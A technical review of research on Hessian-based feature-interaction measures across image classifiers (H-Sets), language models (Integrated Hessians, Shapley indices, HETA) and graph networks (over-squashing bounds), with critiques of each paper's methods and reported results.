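Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues avoid the full table in *H-Sets* by computing rows only for promising pixels. Their earlier workshop paper, *Hessian Sets*, dealt only with pairs. The new method grows pairs into sets of thousands of inputs:

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate network that outlines objects and their parts, divides the photograph into regions.
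2. Integrated Gradients ranks all inputs by their importance for the class's logit. The highest-ranked input that lies in a region becomes the seed.
3. The method computes the seed's row of the Hessian. Every input with a score above 0.5 is a candidate.
4. Candidates join the set until it has 2,000 members, or 3,000 for the bird photographs described below. If there are too few, the method computes the rows of the new members and adds the inputs that interact with those.
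5. The method discards the regions that contain the seed and picks the next seed from the remaining ones. It stops after five sets.

The members of a set don't all have to interact with each other, as in the groups that Tsang and colleagues build from overlapping pairs. If the seed's row supplies enough candidates, each member only has to interact with the seed.

The paper is also inconsistent about how it uses the regions. According to its text, SAM guides sets to grow preferentially within one region, but in the printed algorithm the regions affect only the choice of seeds, so a set can spread across the whole photograph.

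### Weighing the sets

Mehrotra and colleagues use the coupling score to find sets but not to judge their importance, because saturation can shrink the scores of an important set. Saturation can also affect the search, because an interaction whose score has shrunk below 0.5 never enters a set.

The method measures a set's importance using first derivatives along the straight path from a black image to the photograph. It draws a random subset of the set and computes how fast the logit changes as all inputs in the subset move together towards their actual values. It then averages the absolute value of this rate over the path. The set's importance is the sum of these averages over 50 to 100 random subsets.

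The paper connects this sum to the *Harsanyi dividend*, the part of a group's effect that no smaller group accounts for. But a set's importance under this formula also includes main effects, even though the method searches for the set's members by looking for interactions. For x₁ + x₂ at (1,1) with a baseline of zero, the pair's dividend is zero because the function is separable, yet the method gives the pair a value of √2, or about 1.41. It also gives each single input a value of 1, for a total of 3.41, more than the output change of 2 that the paper states as an upper limit.

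### Faithfulness and sparsity

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on four convolutional networks, using ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species. They left transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, for future work.

The main measure is ROAD, which is similar to remove-and-retrain but doesn't retrain the network. It removes the most important pixels step by step, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels, and averages the drop in the classifier's output for the original class. A larger drop means a more faithful explanation. The table compares the method with Integrated Gradients, Archipelago (Tsang and colleagues' method, which uses two squared corner differences), and MoXI, which reveals image patches one at a time, always picking the one that helps the classifier most.

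| Data and network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
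| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets has the highest value in every row, though often by a small margin. An appendix adds DeepLIFT, an older method that rates inputs one by one and ignores interactions. On ImageNet, DeepLIFT scored higher than H-Sets on both VGG16 (0.43 to 0.34) and DenseNet121 (0.425 to 0.38).

A second measure is the correlation between the importance of randomly chosen pixels and the change in the logit when they are removed. H-Sets came first or tied for first in six of eight cases, although the paper reports that it consistently did best. Its correlation was below 0.13 in all but one case, so none of the methods predicted these changes well.

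The sparsity results look stronger. Mehrotra and colleagues measure sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all inputs are equally important and close to 1 if a few inputs have all the importance. H-Sets scored 0.94 to 0.98 on ImageNet and 0.89 to 0.93 on CUB. It was best or tied for best among the main methods in six of eight cases.

Most of this follows from the size limit. If m of n inputs share all the importance equally, the Gini index is 1 − m/n. Five full sets of 2,000 inputs contain 10,000 of the 150,528 inputs, so the formula gives 0.93 regardless of which inputs they are. The paper's results for different size limits, using MobileNetV3 on ImageNet, closely match this formula.

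| Inputs per set | Sparsity from the formula | Reported sparsity | Reported faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The method takes 16 to 46 seconds per photograph, while Integrated Gradients takes less than 0.3. For VGG16 on CUB, the time rose from 15.8 seconds with one set to 35.6 with nine, so each extra set added about 2.5 seconds, including the time to weigh it. Most of the time for the first set must go to steps that the method performs once per photograph, so the Hessian is probably not the main reason the method is slower.

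### What the score contributes

H-Sets combines seeds from Integrated Gradients, regions from SAM, rows of the Hessian and a separate weighing step. Mehrotra and colleagues varied the first two by replacing the seeds with random ones and replacing SAM with QuickShift, an older program that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, or with no segmentation. The table shows their faithfulness results, averaged over the four networks.

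| Seeds | Segmentation | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | SAM | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | QuickShift | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | none | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Random | SAM | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Random | none | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| *Integrated Gradients alone, without sets* | | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Segmentation contributes little. Adding SAM raises the average by 0.02 on ImageNet, with nearly all of the gain coming from one network, and by 0.04 on CUB. Adding it makes no difference when the seeds are random. The choice of seeds matters more, since with SAM, choosing them by Integrated Gradients instead of at random adds 0.07 on ImageNet and 0.11 on CUB.

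No experiment tests the method without the coupling score, so the score's contribution is unknown. A direct test would keep the seeds and the weighing step but fill each set with the 2,000 inputs nearest the seed, or with the highest-ranked inputs in its region.

The results contain some indirect evidence, most of which suggests a small contribution. Varying the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 left faithfulness between 0.37 and 0.41 on ImageNet, with no clear trend. The paper interprets this as robustness, but the close fit to the sparsity formula suggests that the sets usually fill up at any of these thresholds. If the highest-scoring candidates join first, as an appendix diagram indicates, and the seed's row has enough of them, the threshold has no effect on the set. Faithfulness was also highest with only 250 inputs per set, so growing the sets further did not help.

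The comparison also includes two older methods, which search for the sparse image change that most increases the classifier's error. One uses only the gradient, and the other adds the input Hessian of the error. The two methods had the same average faithfulness, to two decimal places, for all eight combinations of data and network. This is weak evidence about H-Sets, because H-Sets smooths the network first, whereas the exact Hessian of the error in a ReLU network, like that of a class probability, contains only mechanical interaction.

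The best evidence for the score comes from random seeds without segmentation, because only the score then determines which inputs join a seed. This version reached 0.27 on ImageNet, while Integrated Gradients alone reached 0.18. On CUB, however, it did worse than Integrated Gradients alone. ROAD may also favour compact sets of any kind, because it can restore a scattered pixel from its neighbours more easily than a whole patch.

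*H-Sets* also reports a test on DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with an added patch that correlates with the correct answer, so a classifier can learn to use the patch and ignore the digit. The concern was that SAM might shift the explanation towards the digit, because it looks for objects. In the example shown, the explanation highlights the patch. This is reassuring about SAM, but the evidence is a single figure without numbers. It is also weak evidence about the score, because Integrated Gradients may already have placed the seed in the patch. In its appendix, *H-Sets* attributes the result to importance values derived strictly from second derivatives, although the method computes them from first derivatives.

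### Negative coupling

The method accepts a pair if its score is above 0.5, so it treats a score of −5 as no interaction. This excludes pairs of inputs that can substitute for each other. If either of two markings is enough to identify a bird, the logit might behave like x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, whose score is −1.

A set chosen by this score can also include one side of an edge and leave out the other, even though the classifier responds to the contrast between them. For example, the unit max(0, x₁ − x₂) responds when the first pixel is brighter than the second. Its weights are 1 and −1, and a smoothed ReLU always curves upwards, so the unit contributes negatively to the pair's score whenever it raises the logit. Two pixels on the same side of the edge have weights of the same sign, so their score is positive.

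The signed threshold may come from a misquoted criterion. Friedman and Popescu count two variables as interacting if the average squared score is above zero, but *H-Sets* omits the square. Comparing the score's absolute value with the threshold would fix the problem without extra computation, though the paper does not test this.

### A smoothing formula with a jump

In place of ReLU, Mehrotra and colleagues use this function:

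h(z) = 1 + z/√(z² + τ) for z < 0, and h(z) = z/√(z² + τ) for z ≥ 0.

As printed, h cannot substitute for ReLU. It rises to 1 just below zero, drops to 0 at zero and then rises towards 1 again. At z = 5, h gives 1, whereas ReLU gives 5. The published appendix repeats the formula with τ = 0.001.

The formula comes from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), which describes attacks on explanations. In that paper, h replaces the slope of ReLU during the backward pass and leaves the network's output unchanged. The H-Sets code probably does the same, because a network whose hidden units never exceeded 1 would no longer classify photographs properly.

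Even as a slope, h should not drop from 1 to 0 at zero. A smooth alternative, ½(1 + z/√(z² + τ)), rises steadily from 0 to 1. On both sides of zero, the derivative of h is exactly twice that of this alternative. Automatic differentiation treats the two branches separately and misses the drop between them, so it doubles the coupling that arises in each hidden unit. If most of the other units are far enough from zero to have the right slope, the whole score roughly doubles, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. Faithfulness on ImageNet was 0.37 at a threshold of 0.2, 0.38 at 0.3 and 0.37 at 0.5, so the mistake probably made little difference to the results.

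The choice of τ could matter more. With τ = 0.001, the derivative of h is 32 at z = 0, 0.87 at z = 0.1 and 0.008 at z = 0.5. A row of scores therefore depends mainly on the few hidden units that are close to their kinks for that photograph. A larger τ would make more units contribute and could change which pixels are in a set, but the paper reports results for only one value.

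## Language models trained on known rules: does the score recover them?

A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so language models convert each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called its *embedding* or word vector, and compute with those. This makes differentiation possible, but if each vector contains d numbers, a pair of words has a d × d block of coupling scores instead of a single score. In RoBERTa-base, a medium-sized language model with d = 768, one block has 589,824 entries.

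*Hessian × input* reduces the block to one number. For two words with vectors a and b, it multiplies each score by the two vector entries it belongs to and adds up the results:

sum over all p and q of aₚ · b_q · ∂²f/∂aₚ∂b_q.

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) uses the same products under the name Hessian × Product. For example, if a = (1, 2), b = (3, −1), and the block has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the result is 1 · 3 · 1 + 2 · (−1) · 2 = −1.

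Suppose we multiply the two words' embeddings, a and b, by s and t, so that the network receives s·a and t·b. The sum equals the mixed derivative of the output with respect to s and t at s = t = 1. It measures whether scaling up one word's embedding changes the effect of scaling up the other's. It also stays the same if we rotate the axes of the embedding space and adjust the network to match, which matters because those axes are arbitrary.

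The score also takes little computation. One Hessian-vector product, with the first word's vector a in that word's positions and zeros elsewhere, gives a result that can be multiplied by the other words' vectors to get the first word's scores with all of them. A 14-word sentence therefore needs 14 products. Integrated Hessians, with vectors of zeros as the baseline, computes a weighted average of the same sum at many points between the baseline and the sentence.

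No word corresponds to s = 0.9, and training determines the output only for vectors of actual words. The function can take almost any value between those vectors, as in the saturated exclusive-or network. A corner difference that replaces whole words avoids points between word vectors, but the new sentence may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Three artificial languages

To find out which methods cope with this, one needs a model whose rules are known. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to distinguish well-formed strings from corrupted ones in three invented languages:

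- In the *identity* language, the first two symbols are equal and the rest are random. There are three symbols, and changing one of the first two turns *aabcb* into the corrupted string *cabcb*.
- The *bracket* language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. A corrupted string has one bracket changed to any other.
- In the *palindrome* language, the second half mirrors the first, with capitals for the mirrored symbols, as in *abBA*.

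The reported results are for a one-layer LSTM network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a memory of 20 numbers. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, gave similar results. All the networks reached 100 percent accuracy on training and test strings, so they almost certainly learned the rule.

The answer key lists the symbols that depend on each other: the first two symbols, the two brackets of a pair, or a symbol and its mirror image. For each such symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked all other positions by their interaction scores with it. The true partner gets 1 if it ranks first and 0 if it ranks last, so random scores average about 0.5.

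The derivative methods were Hessian × input, Integrated Hessians and a plain Hessian that squares the second derivative. The replacement methods included the Shapley interaction index, which averages corner differences over subsets of the other symbols, and *group ablation*, the change in output when both symbols are replaced at once. Jumelet and Zuidema tried replacing symbols with vectors of zeros, with symbols from random well-formed or corrupted strings, and with fixed counterparts that preserve the structure, such as round brackets for square ones.

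| Method | Baseline | Identity | Brackets | Palindromes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Hessian | none | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Hessian × input | none | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Hessians | zeros | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Hessians | well-formed strings | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Hessians | corrupted strings | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Hessians | fixed swap | not reported | 0.84 | 0.64 |
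| Shapley interaction index | zeros | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Shapley interaction index | well-formed strings | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | corrupted strings | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Shapley interaction index | fixed swap | not reported | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Group ablation | well-formed strings | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Group ablation | fixed swap | not reported | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Derivatives recovered the identity rule, and Integrated Hessians with well-formed baselines recovered it perfectly, so the paper's conclusion that Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" is too strong. But the identity language has only one dependency, always in the same place. In the other two languages, a symbol's partner depends on the rest of the string, and the two methods that differentiate only at the string itself did about as well as guessing. Integrated Hessians did better than guessing.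 They did worse than the Shapley index with the same baseline, except when the baseline was zeros.

Tsang and colleagues' Archipelago also replaces symbols but did badly on brackets, where its best result was 0.55, so replacing symbols does not guarantee success.

### Why the replacement matters so much

The fixed swap suits the bracket language because, with a perfect classifier, a bracket and its true partner get a larger corner difference than two brackets from different pairs. This classifier outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for all others. Swapping one bracket of a pair makes the string ill-formed, but swapping both gives the matching pair [ ], so the string stays well-formed. The corner difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For brackets from two different pairs, swapping both breaks both pairs, so the corner difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

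Group ablation should then produce no change for a true pair and a drop for any other pair. The formula as printed in the paper would rank the true partner last, so the perfect result must come from a ranking with the opposite sign.

A similar calculation for the identity language suggests why Integrated Hessians fell from 1.00 to 0.31 with corrupted baselines. Take a string that starts with *aa*. A well-formed baseline starts with *bb* or *cc* two thirds of the time, which gives a corner difference of 2, and with *aa* the rest of the time, which gives 0, so the average is 4/3. Of the six possible corrupted beginnings, four share a symbol with *aa* in the same position. These four contribute nothing, because a symbol that equals its baseline has no measured interaction. The other two, *bc* and *cb*, give 1 each, so the average is 1/3.

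The signal is only a quarter as strong. That is still enough for the Shapley index, because with an ideal classifier the index is exactly 0 for every irrelevant position. Integrated Hessians also depends on how the network behaves between the symbols, which may have obscured the weaker signal.

However, the answer key is imperfect, because brackets from different pairs also interact. Once one pair is broken, breaking another changes nothing, which is why the corner difference is 1. Perfect accuracy does not determine which interaction is strongest in the network, so a derivative method could be right about the function and still disagree with the key. But the Shapley index recovered the key from the same network, so the low results cannot mean that the network failed to learn the pairs.

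In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) trained a 760-parameter transformer to add and subtract integers from −9 to 9. When the second number was −5, Integrated Hessians correctly highlighted the interaction between the minus sign and the −5. But it also gave the minus sign an effect of its own, although a minus sign has no effect on average when the number after it is unknown. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's objection to the method's self terms therefore also applies to a trained language-like model.

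Integrated Hessians does much better when the inputs are ordinary numbers. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) tested it on twelve functions with known interactions, using 10,000 data points for each. On softplus networks, its 15 highest-ranked pairs included an average of 94 percent of the true pairs. The paper's own method reached 95 percent, and the weight-based method of Tsang and colleagues reached 67 percent. With numerical inputs, the data fill much of the space that the path crosses, so training constrains the function there. The contrast suggests that the gaps between symbols cause much of the weaker performance on symbolic inputs, though the networks and tasks also differ.

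### Grammar in RoBERTa

Natural language has no complete list of which words interact, so Jumelet and Zuidema used grammatical dependencies as a partial one. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", "sugar" depends on "mixed". They tested a version of RoBERTa-base trained further to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, and took the dependencies from a standard parser. The measure was again the rank of the true partner, here the word that each word depends on.

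| Method | Baseline of zeros | Padding symbol as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Group ablation | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Integrated Hessians came last with both baselines. As with the brackets, the model cannot be the only reason, since other methods found much more of the grammar in it. Still, 0.5 is easy to beat. A word often depends on one of its neighbours, so a method that simply ranked nearby words highest would probably beat 0.5 too.

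The sentences had at most 14 words because exact Shapley indices require the model's output for every subset of words, up to 16,384 per sentence. Jumelet and Zuidema left out both methods based on a single Hessian because computing the full Hessian would take too much computing time. With 14 words and 768 numbers per word, the full Hessian does require 10,752 Hessian-vector products, but Hessian × input requires only 14, so they could have included it.

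Zeros were a poor baseline for the artificial languages but gave two of the three replacement methods their best result on RoBERTa, so a baseline chosen on a toy problem may be the wrong one for a real model. In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, the thesis that includes these experiments, Jumelet (2024) warns that success in a toy domain does not necessarily carry over to natural language.

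### Models that compare two inputs

Derivatives have a natural advantage in models that rate how similar two inputs are. Such a model turns each input into a vector and multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products. Its output is g₁(x)h₁(y) + g₂(x)h₂(y) + …, where x and y are the two inputs. The coupling score of a number xᵢ from the first input and a number yⱼ from the second is therefore

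sum over m of (∂gₘ/∂xᵢ) · (∂hₘ/∂yⱼ).

This contains only first derivatives, so it needs no smoothing even in a ReLU network. The coupling comes from the final multiplication, like the product terms in attention.

Results for text have nevertheless been disappointing. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) compared explanations with known interactions between words in a specially designed task. The average similarity was 0.62 for Hessian × Product, 0.67 for a baseline built on the word embeddings, and 0.81 for BiLRP, which sends importance values backwards through the network under modified rules. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* had proved that, for the ReLU-type networks it considers, BiLRP without the modification is the same as Hessian × Product, so the modified rules improved on the exact derivative.

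A derivative method did much better with images and captions. Baniecki and colleagues arranged four labelled photographs in a grid, gave the model a text naming one to four of the objects, and measured what share of the interaction fell between each word and the right photograph. Random scores would reach 0.25. exCLIP uses products of first derivatives but integrates them over points between a baseline and the input, as *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes for this type of method. FIxLIP instead removes words and parts of the image.

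| Model and method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, exCLIP (derivatives) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| CLIP, FIxLIP (removal) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| MetaCLIP-2, exCLIP (derivatives) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| MetaCLIP-2, FIxLIP (removal) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The derivative method did better in seven of the eight comparisons, including all four on MetaCLIP-2, which has two billion parameters, so it can work on large transformers. Baniecki and colleagues' approach, which removes words and measures how the importance of each image patch changes, did as well as the derivative method or better in most cases.

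### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers in this line of work have applied input Hessians to language models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) rates how much each word contributes to the model's next word. It combines second derivatives with the change in the model's predictions when the word is masked, and weights both by how strongly attention links the word to the prediction.

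As defined in the main text, the second-derivative part measures curvature within a single word's vector, not coupling between words. It multiplies the Hessian by random numbers in one word's positions and keeps only the results for that word, so it uses only the word's own diagonal block. An appendix instead defines the quantity using the word's entire rows of the Hessian, which would include coupling.

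Even so, the paper's tests of the separate parts are informative, since they set second derivatives against masking.

| Test | Second derivatives only | Masking only |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, Soft-NC (higher is better) | 2.89 | 2.23 |
| Faithfulness, Soft-NS (higher is better) | 1.45 | 1.21 |
| Faithfulness error (lower is better) | 0.254 | 0.179 |
| Change under small noise (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.022 |
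| Agreement between active and passive sentences | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Agreement with annotated words | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Second derivatives scored better on two measures of faithfulness and worse on a third. They were four times as sensitive to noise in the word vectors, and their ranking of words changed more when a sentence was changed from active to passive. The full combination did better than either part on every test except sensitivity to noise, where masking alone was slightly better. Pramanik and colleagues also report a measure of whether importance falls on the relevant passage, but its values reach 5.10 when its definition allows no more than 1.

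Masking also makes it easier to choose the unit of analysis. *SPEX* (2025) learns how a language model's output depends on which parts of a text are masked, and looks for a small number of strong interactions. In one example, the three-way interaction it ranked as most important was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. It recovered more human-labelled interactions than two other masking-based indices at every number of masked texts tried. A Hessian covers only pairs, so it could not find a group of three sentences directly.

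Baniecki and colleagues tested pairs of words in Gemma 3, a family of language models with up to 27 billion parameters, on 21 prompts with hand-labelled interactions such as "not bad". They masked words and recorded how the importance of the other words changed, measuring importance with a method that traces it back through the attention layers. They compared this approach only with importance values for single words, and describe the test as a qualitative showcase. They avoided input Hessians because these take a lot of computation, are zero for ReLU networks and offer no natural way to group inputs. Computation is less of a problem for Hessian × input, which takes one product per word, and the problem of zero second derivatives does not apply to language models with smooth activation functions.

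## Graph networks: how much coupling an architecture allows

The methods described so far measure coupling in a trained network. For graph networks, second derivatives can also show before training what a network cannot learn.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule and the bonds between them. Each node has numbers that encode, for example, the type of atom. In each layer of a *graph network*, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours and passes the result through an activation function. After one layer, a node's numbers depend on nodes up to one edge away, and after two layers on nodes up to two edges away. To predict a property of the whole graph, a final step called the *readout* takes the sum, mean or maximum of the numbers across all nodes.

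The number of nodes within reach can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but each node stores only a fixed quantity of numbers. Information from distant nodes tends to get lost as a result, which is known as *over-squashing*. Alon and Yahav first noticed the problem in experiments, according to *Exposition on Over-squashing Problem of GNNs* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023). Later work studied it using the first derivative of one node's final numbers with respect to another node's input.

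For networks with a single output y for the whole graph, Di Giovanni, Rusch and colleagues (2023), in *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?*, use the coupling score instead. They define the *mixing* of nodes v and u as

mix(v, u) = the maximum of |∂²y/∂xᵥ∂xᵤ| over all possible inputs.

If each node has several numbers, the maximum also covers every pair with one number from each node. Di Giovanni and colleagues measure over-squashing as 1/mix(v, u).

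### The bound, term by term

In an ordinary network, each hidden unit contributes its downstream gradient times σ″ times two first derivatives to the score. The bound on mixing has the same structure, with every factor at its largest possible size. For a network with m layers whose messages are weighted sums, it is

mix(v, u) ≤ sum over k and j of c^(2m−k−1) · w^(2m−k) · (S^(m−k))ⱼᵥ · (S^(m−k))ⱼᵤ · (sum over i of (S^k)ᵢⱼ).

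Here j is a node where information from v and u meets, and k is the number of layers left after that, from 0 to m − 1.

- **Graph structure.** The matrix S has an entry for every pair of nodes, giving the strength of the link between them in one layer. Its power S^(m−k) adds up all walks of m − k steps, so the two factors with v and u measure how well each can reach j. The last factor measures how well j can reach the rest of the graph in the remaining k layers.
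- **Weights.** The number w is the most that any layer's weights can stretch their input. It occurs m − k times on the way from v, m − k times on the way from u, and k times after the meeting.
- **Activation function.** The number c is the largest value of |σ′| or |σ″|, whichever is greater. It is 1 for tanh.
- **Depth.** Each extra layer adds a term to the sum and allows longer walks.

Some networks, such as GatedGCN, compute each message as a nonlinear function of both the sender's and the receiver's numbers. The message can then couple the two nodes by itself, which adds another term to the bound.

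### A path of five nodes

In a graph of five nodes in a row, each node starts with one number, x₁ to x₅, and the output is the sum of the nodes' final numbers. After one layer, node 2 depends on x₁ and node 4 on x₅, but no node depends on both. No term in the sum contains both x₁ and x₅, so their score is zero whatever the weights. After two layers, node 3 has received both. In general, two nodes at distance r need at least r/2 layers, rounded up, for a nonzero score, because a node at or near the midpoint can receive information from both.

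Suppose each node adds up its neighbours' numbers and ignores its own. A common normalisation divides each message by √(d₁d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of edges at the sending and receiving nodes. The four links on the path have strengths 0.71, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, whose product is 1/8. With two layers of tanh units, the bound is w⁴/8, or 0.125 for w = 1. The true maximum for this network is about 0.058, because the units cannot all be at their steepest while node 3 is at its most curved. A single tanh unit connected directly to both end nodes of the path, with weights of 1, would reach 0.77.

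When w = 1, each extra edge in the path halves the bound. The last column below gives the smallest w for which the bound allows a mixing of 0.77.

| Distance between the ends | Fewest layers | Bound for w = 1 | w needed for 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.125 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.002 | 1.82 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.000002 | 1.91 |

The alternative to larger weights is more layers. A third layer on the five-node path raises the bound for w = 1 from 0.125 to 0.31, because the information can now also meet at nodes 2 and 4, or at node 3 with one layer to spare. Di Giovanni and colleagues prefer this option because large weights may make a network generalise worse.

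They also derive a minimum depth for networks with w ≤ 1. One term in the formula is a quarter of the *commute time*, the average number of steps a random walk takes from one node to the other and back. On a path of ten edges, the commute time from end to end is 200, so this term alone would require 50 layers. But the formula also subtracts a term that is large for graphs with bottlenecks and provably never smaller than the commute-time term, so the result is useful only if the required mixing is large. For the path of ten edges and a mixing of 0.77, the minimum depth is negative, so the formula doesn't rule out any depth.

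### Experiments on molecular graphs

Di Giovanni and colleagues tested the predicted tendencies on 12,000 molecular graphs from ZINC, a chemical database, but used an artificial task instead of a chemical one. They set every node to zero except two, which got random numbers xᵤ and xᵥ between 0 and 1. This let them choose the distance between the two nodes, measured by commute time. They trained four architectures (GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and GatedGCN), each with about 100,000 weights, to output tanh(xᵤ + xᵥ).

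With 11 layers, enough for information from any two nodes to reach a common node, the error of all four networks rose with the commute time. In a further test, the two nodes were at most 14 edges apart, so seven layers were enough for this. But GatedGCN did best with 16 layers and the other three with 32, the most tested. Errors on the training data showed the same patterns, so the networks had trouble fitting the function, not just generalising to new molecules.

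They also varied the target function. The table gives the errors relative to the average size of the target. The third column, the mixing divided by that average, follows from the formulas.

| Target | Mixing | Mixing / average target | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | GatedGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(xᵤ + xᵥ), inputs 0 to 1 | 0.77 | 1.1 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| exp(xᵤ + xᵥ), inputs 0 to 1 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
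| exp(xᵤ + xᵥ), inputs 0 to 1.5 | 20.1 | 3.7 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.014 |

Targets with more mixing had larger errors in every architecture. The raw mixing exaggerates the differences between targets, because multiplying a target by ten also multiplies its mixing by ten without making it harder to learn in relative terms. But the order stays the same after dividing by the average. An ordinary two-layer network that received both numbers directly had an error of about 0.0004 on all three targets, so the functions themselves are not hard to learn.

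Di Giovanni and colleagues used the maximum as the readout, which weakens their experiments slightly. They say it forces the networks to rely on messages, but max(xᵤ, xᵥ) has a corner difference of −1 over the unit square, so it can couple two nodes that have never exchanged a message. The bound on second derivatives doesn't cover this coupling, which lies entirely in the kink at xᵤ = xᵥ. The networks must still have relied on messages to some extent, because the position of the two nodes mattered. Using a sum as the readout would have been a stricter test.

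### What the bound assumes and what it rules out

The bound requires an activation function with a second derivative, so it doesn't apply to ReLU, for which c has no finite value at the kink. The minimum of r/2 layers still holds for ReLU networks with a sum or mean readout, since that argument uses no derivatives. The analysis also excludes networks with attention and allows only a weighted sum after the readout. A nonlinear network at that stage could couple any two nodes, however far apart.

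Di Giovanni and colleagues conclude that a network cannot learn a function whose mixing exceeds the bound. Strictly, this means that the network cannot match the function's second derivatives. It might still predict the values well, because a tiny ripple can have a large coupling score. The corner difference limits how accurate those values can be. If the mixing is at most 0.125, as on the five-node path with two layers and w = 1, the corner difference over the unit square is also at most 0.125 in magnitude. For tanh(x₁ + x₅) it is −0.56, so the network's absolute errors at the four corners must add up to at least 0.43, and at least one must be about 0.11 or more.

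A high bound, however, does not guarantee that the trained network couples the two inputs strongly. Shi and colleagues likewise object that upper bounds on first derivatives do not necessarily measure what actually happens. *Reachability is not enough* (Bianchi, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. Bianchi trained graph networks to copy a label from one marked node on a path to another, at distances from 2 to 10. Six of the architectures could pass information at most 20 edges. (The limit is 20 rather than 40 because the output is at one of the two nodes, so the information has to travel the whole way.) Of the five that learned the task, four had fallen to chance accuracy by distance 15, well within that limit. The fifth, Stable-ChebNet, was still 95 percent accurate at distance 20 and dropped to chance at 21.

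### Second derivatives in trained graph networks

*gLSTM* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured mixed second derivatives in trained graph networks. In its task, a central node has N neighbours, each with a key and a value. Another node, two edges from the centre, holds a query that matches one of the keys, and the central node must output the corresponding value. The network therefore has to couple the query with the neighbours' values. The paper took the largest score between the query and any neighbour's value at each test input, then averaged these maxima over the test inputs.

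In GCN, these scores collapsed above eight neighbours, where accuracy also dropped. In gLSTM, the paper's own network with a larger memory for each node, the scores were higher throughout and levelled off at about the number of neighbours where accuracy began to fall. The size of the first derivatives was a poor guide to accuracy. In GCN it rose back to its initial level above 16 neighbours, but accuracy did not recover. The network's output was still sensitive to the neighbours, but the network no longer selected the right one. The scores do not identify the cause of this failure, because a network that fails to learn the task for any reason need not couple the query with the values.

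### How far trained networks look on benchmark tasks

*On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) uses derivatives to define the *range* of a network's interactions. For an output yᵤ at node u, the range is the average distance from u to all nodes v, weighted by |∂yᵤ/∂xᵥ|. For a single output y for the whole graph, it is the average distance between pairs of nodes u and v, weighted by |∂²y/∂xᵤ∂xᵥ|.

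This second version also includes the diagonal entry of the input Hessian, at distance zero, so the range measures more than coupling. For example, the function (xᵤ − xᵥ)², with the two nodes ten edges apart, has a range of only 5, because half of the weight goes to the nodes' own curvature.

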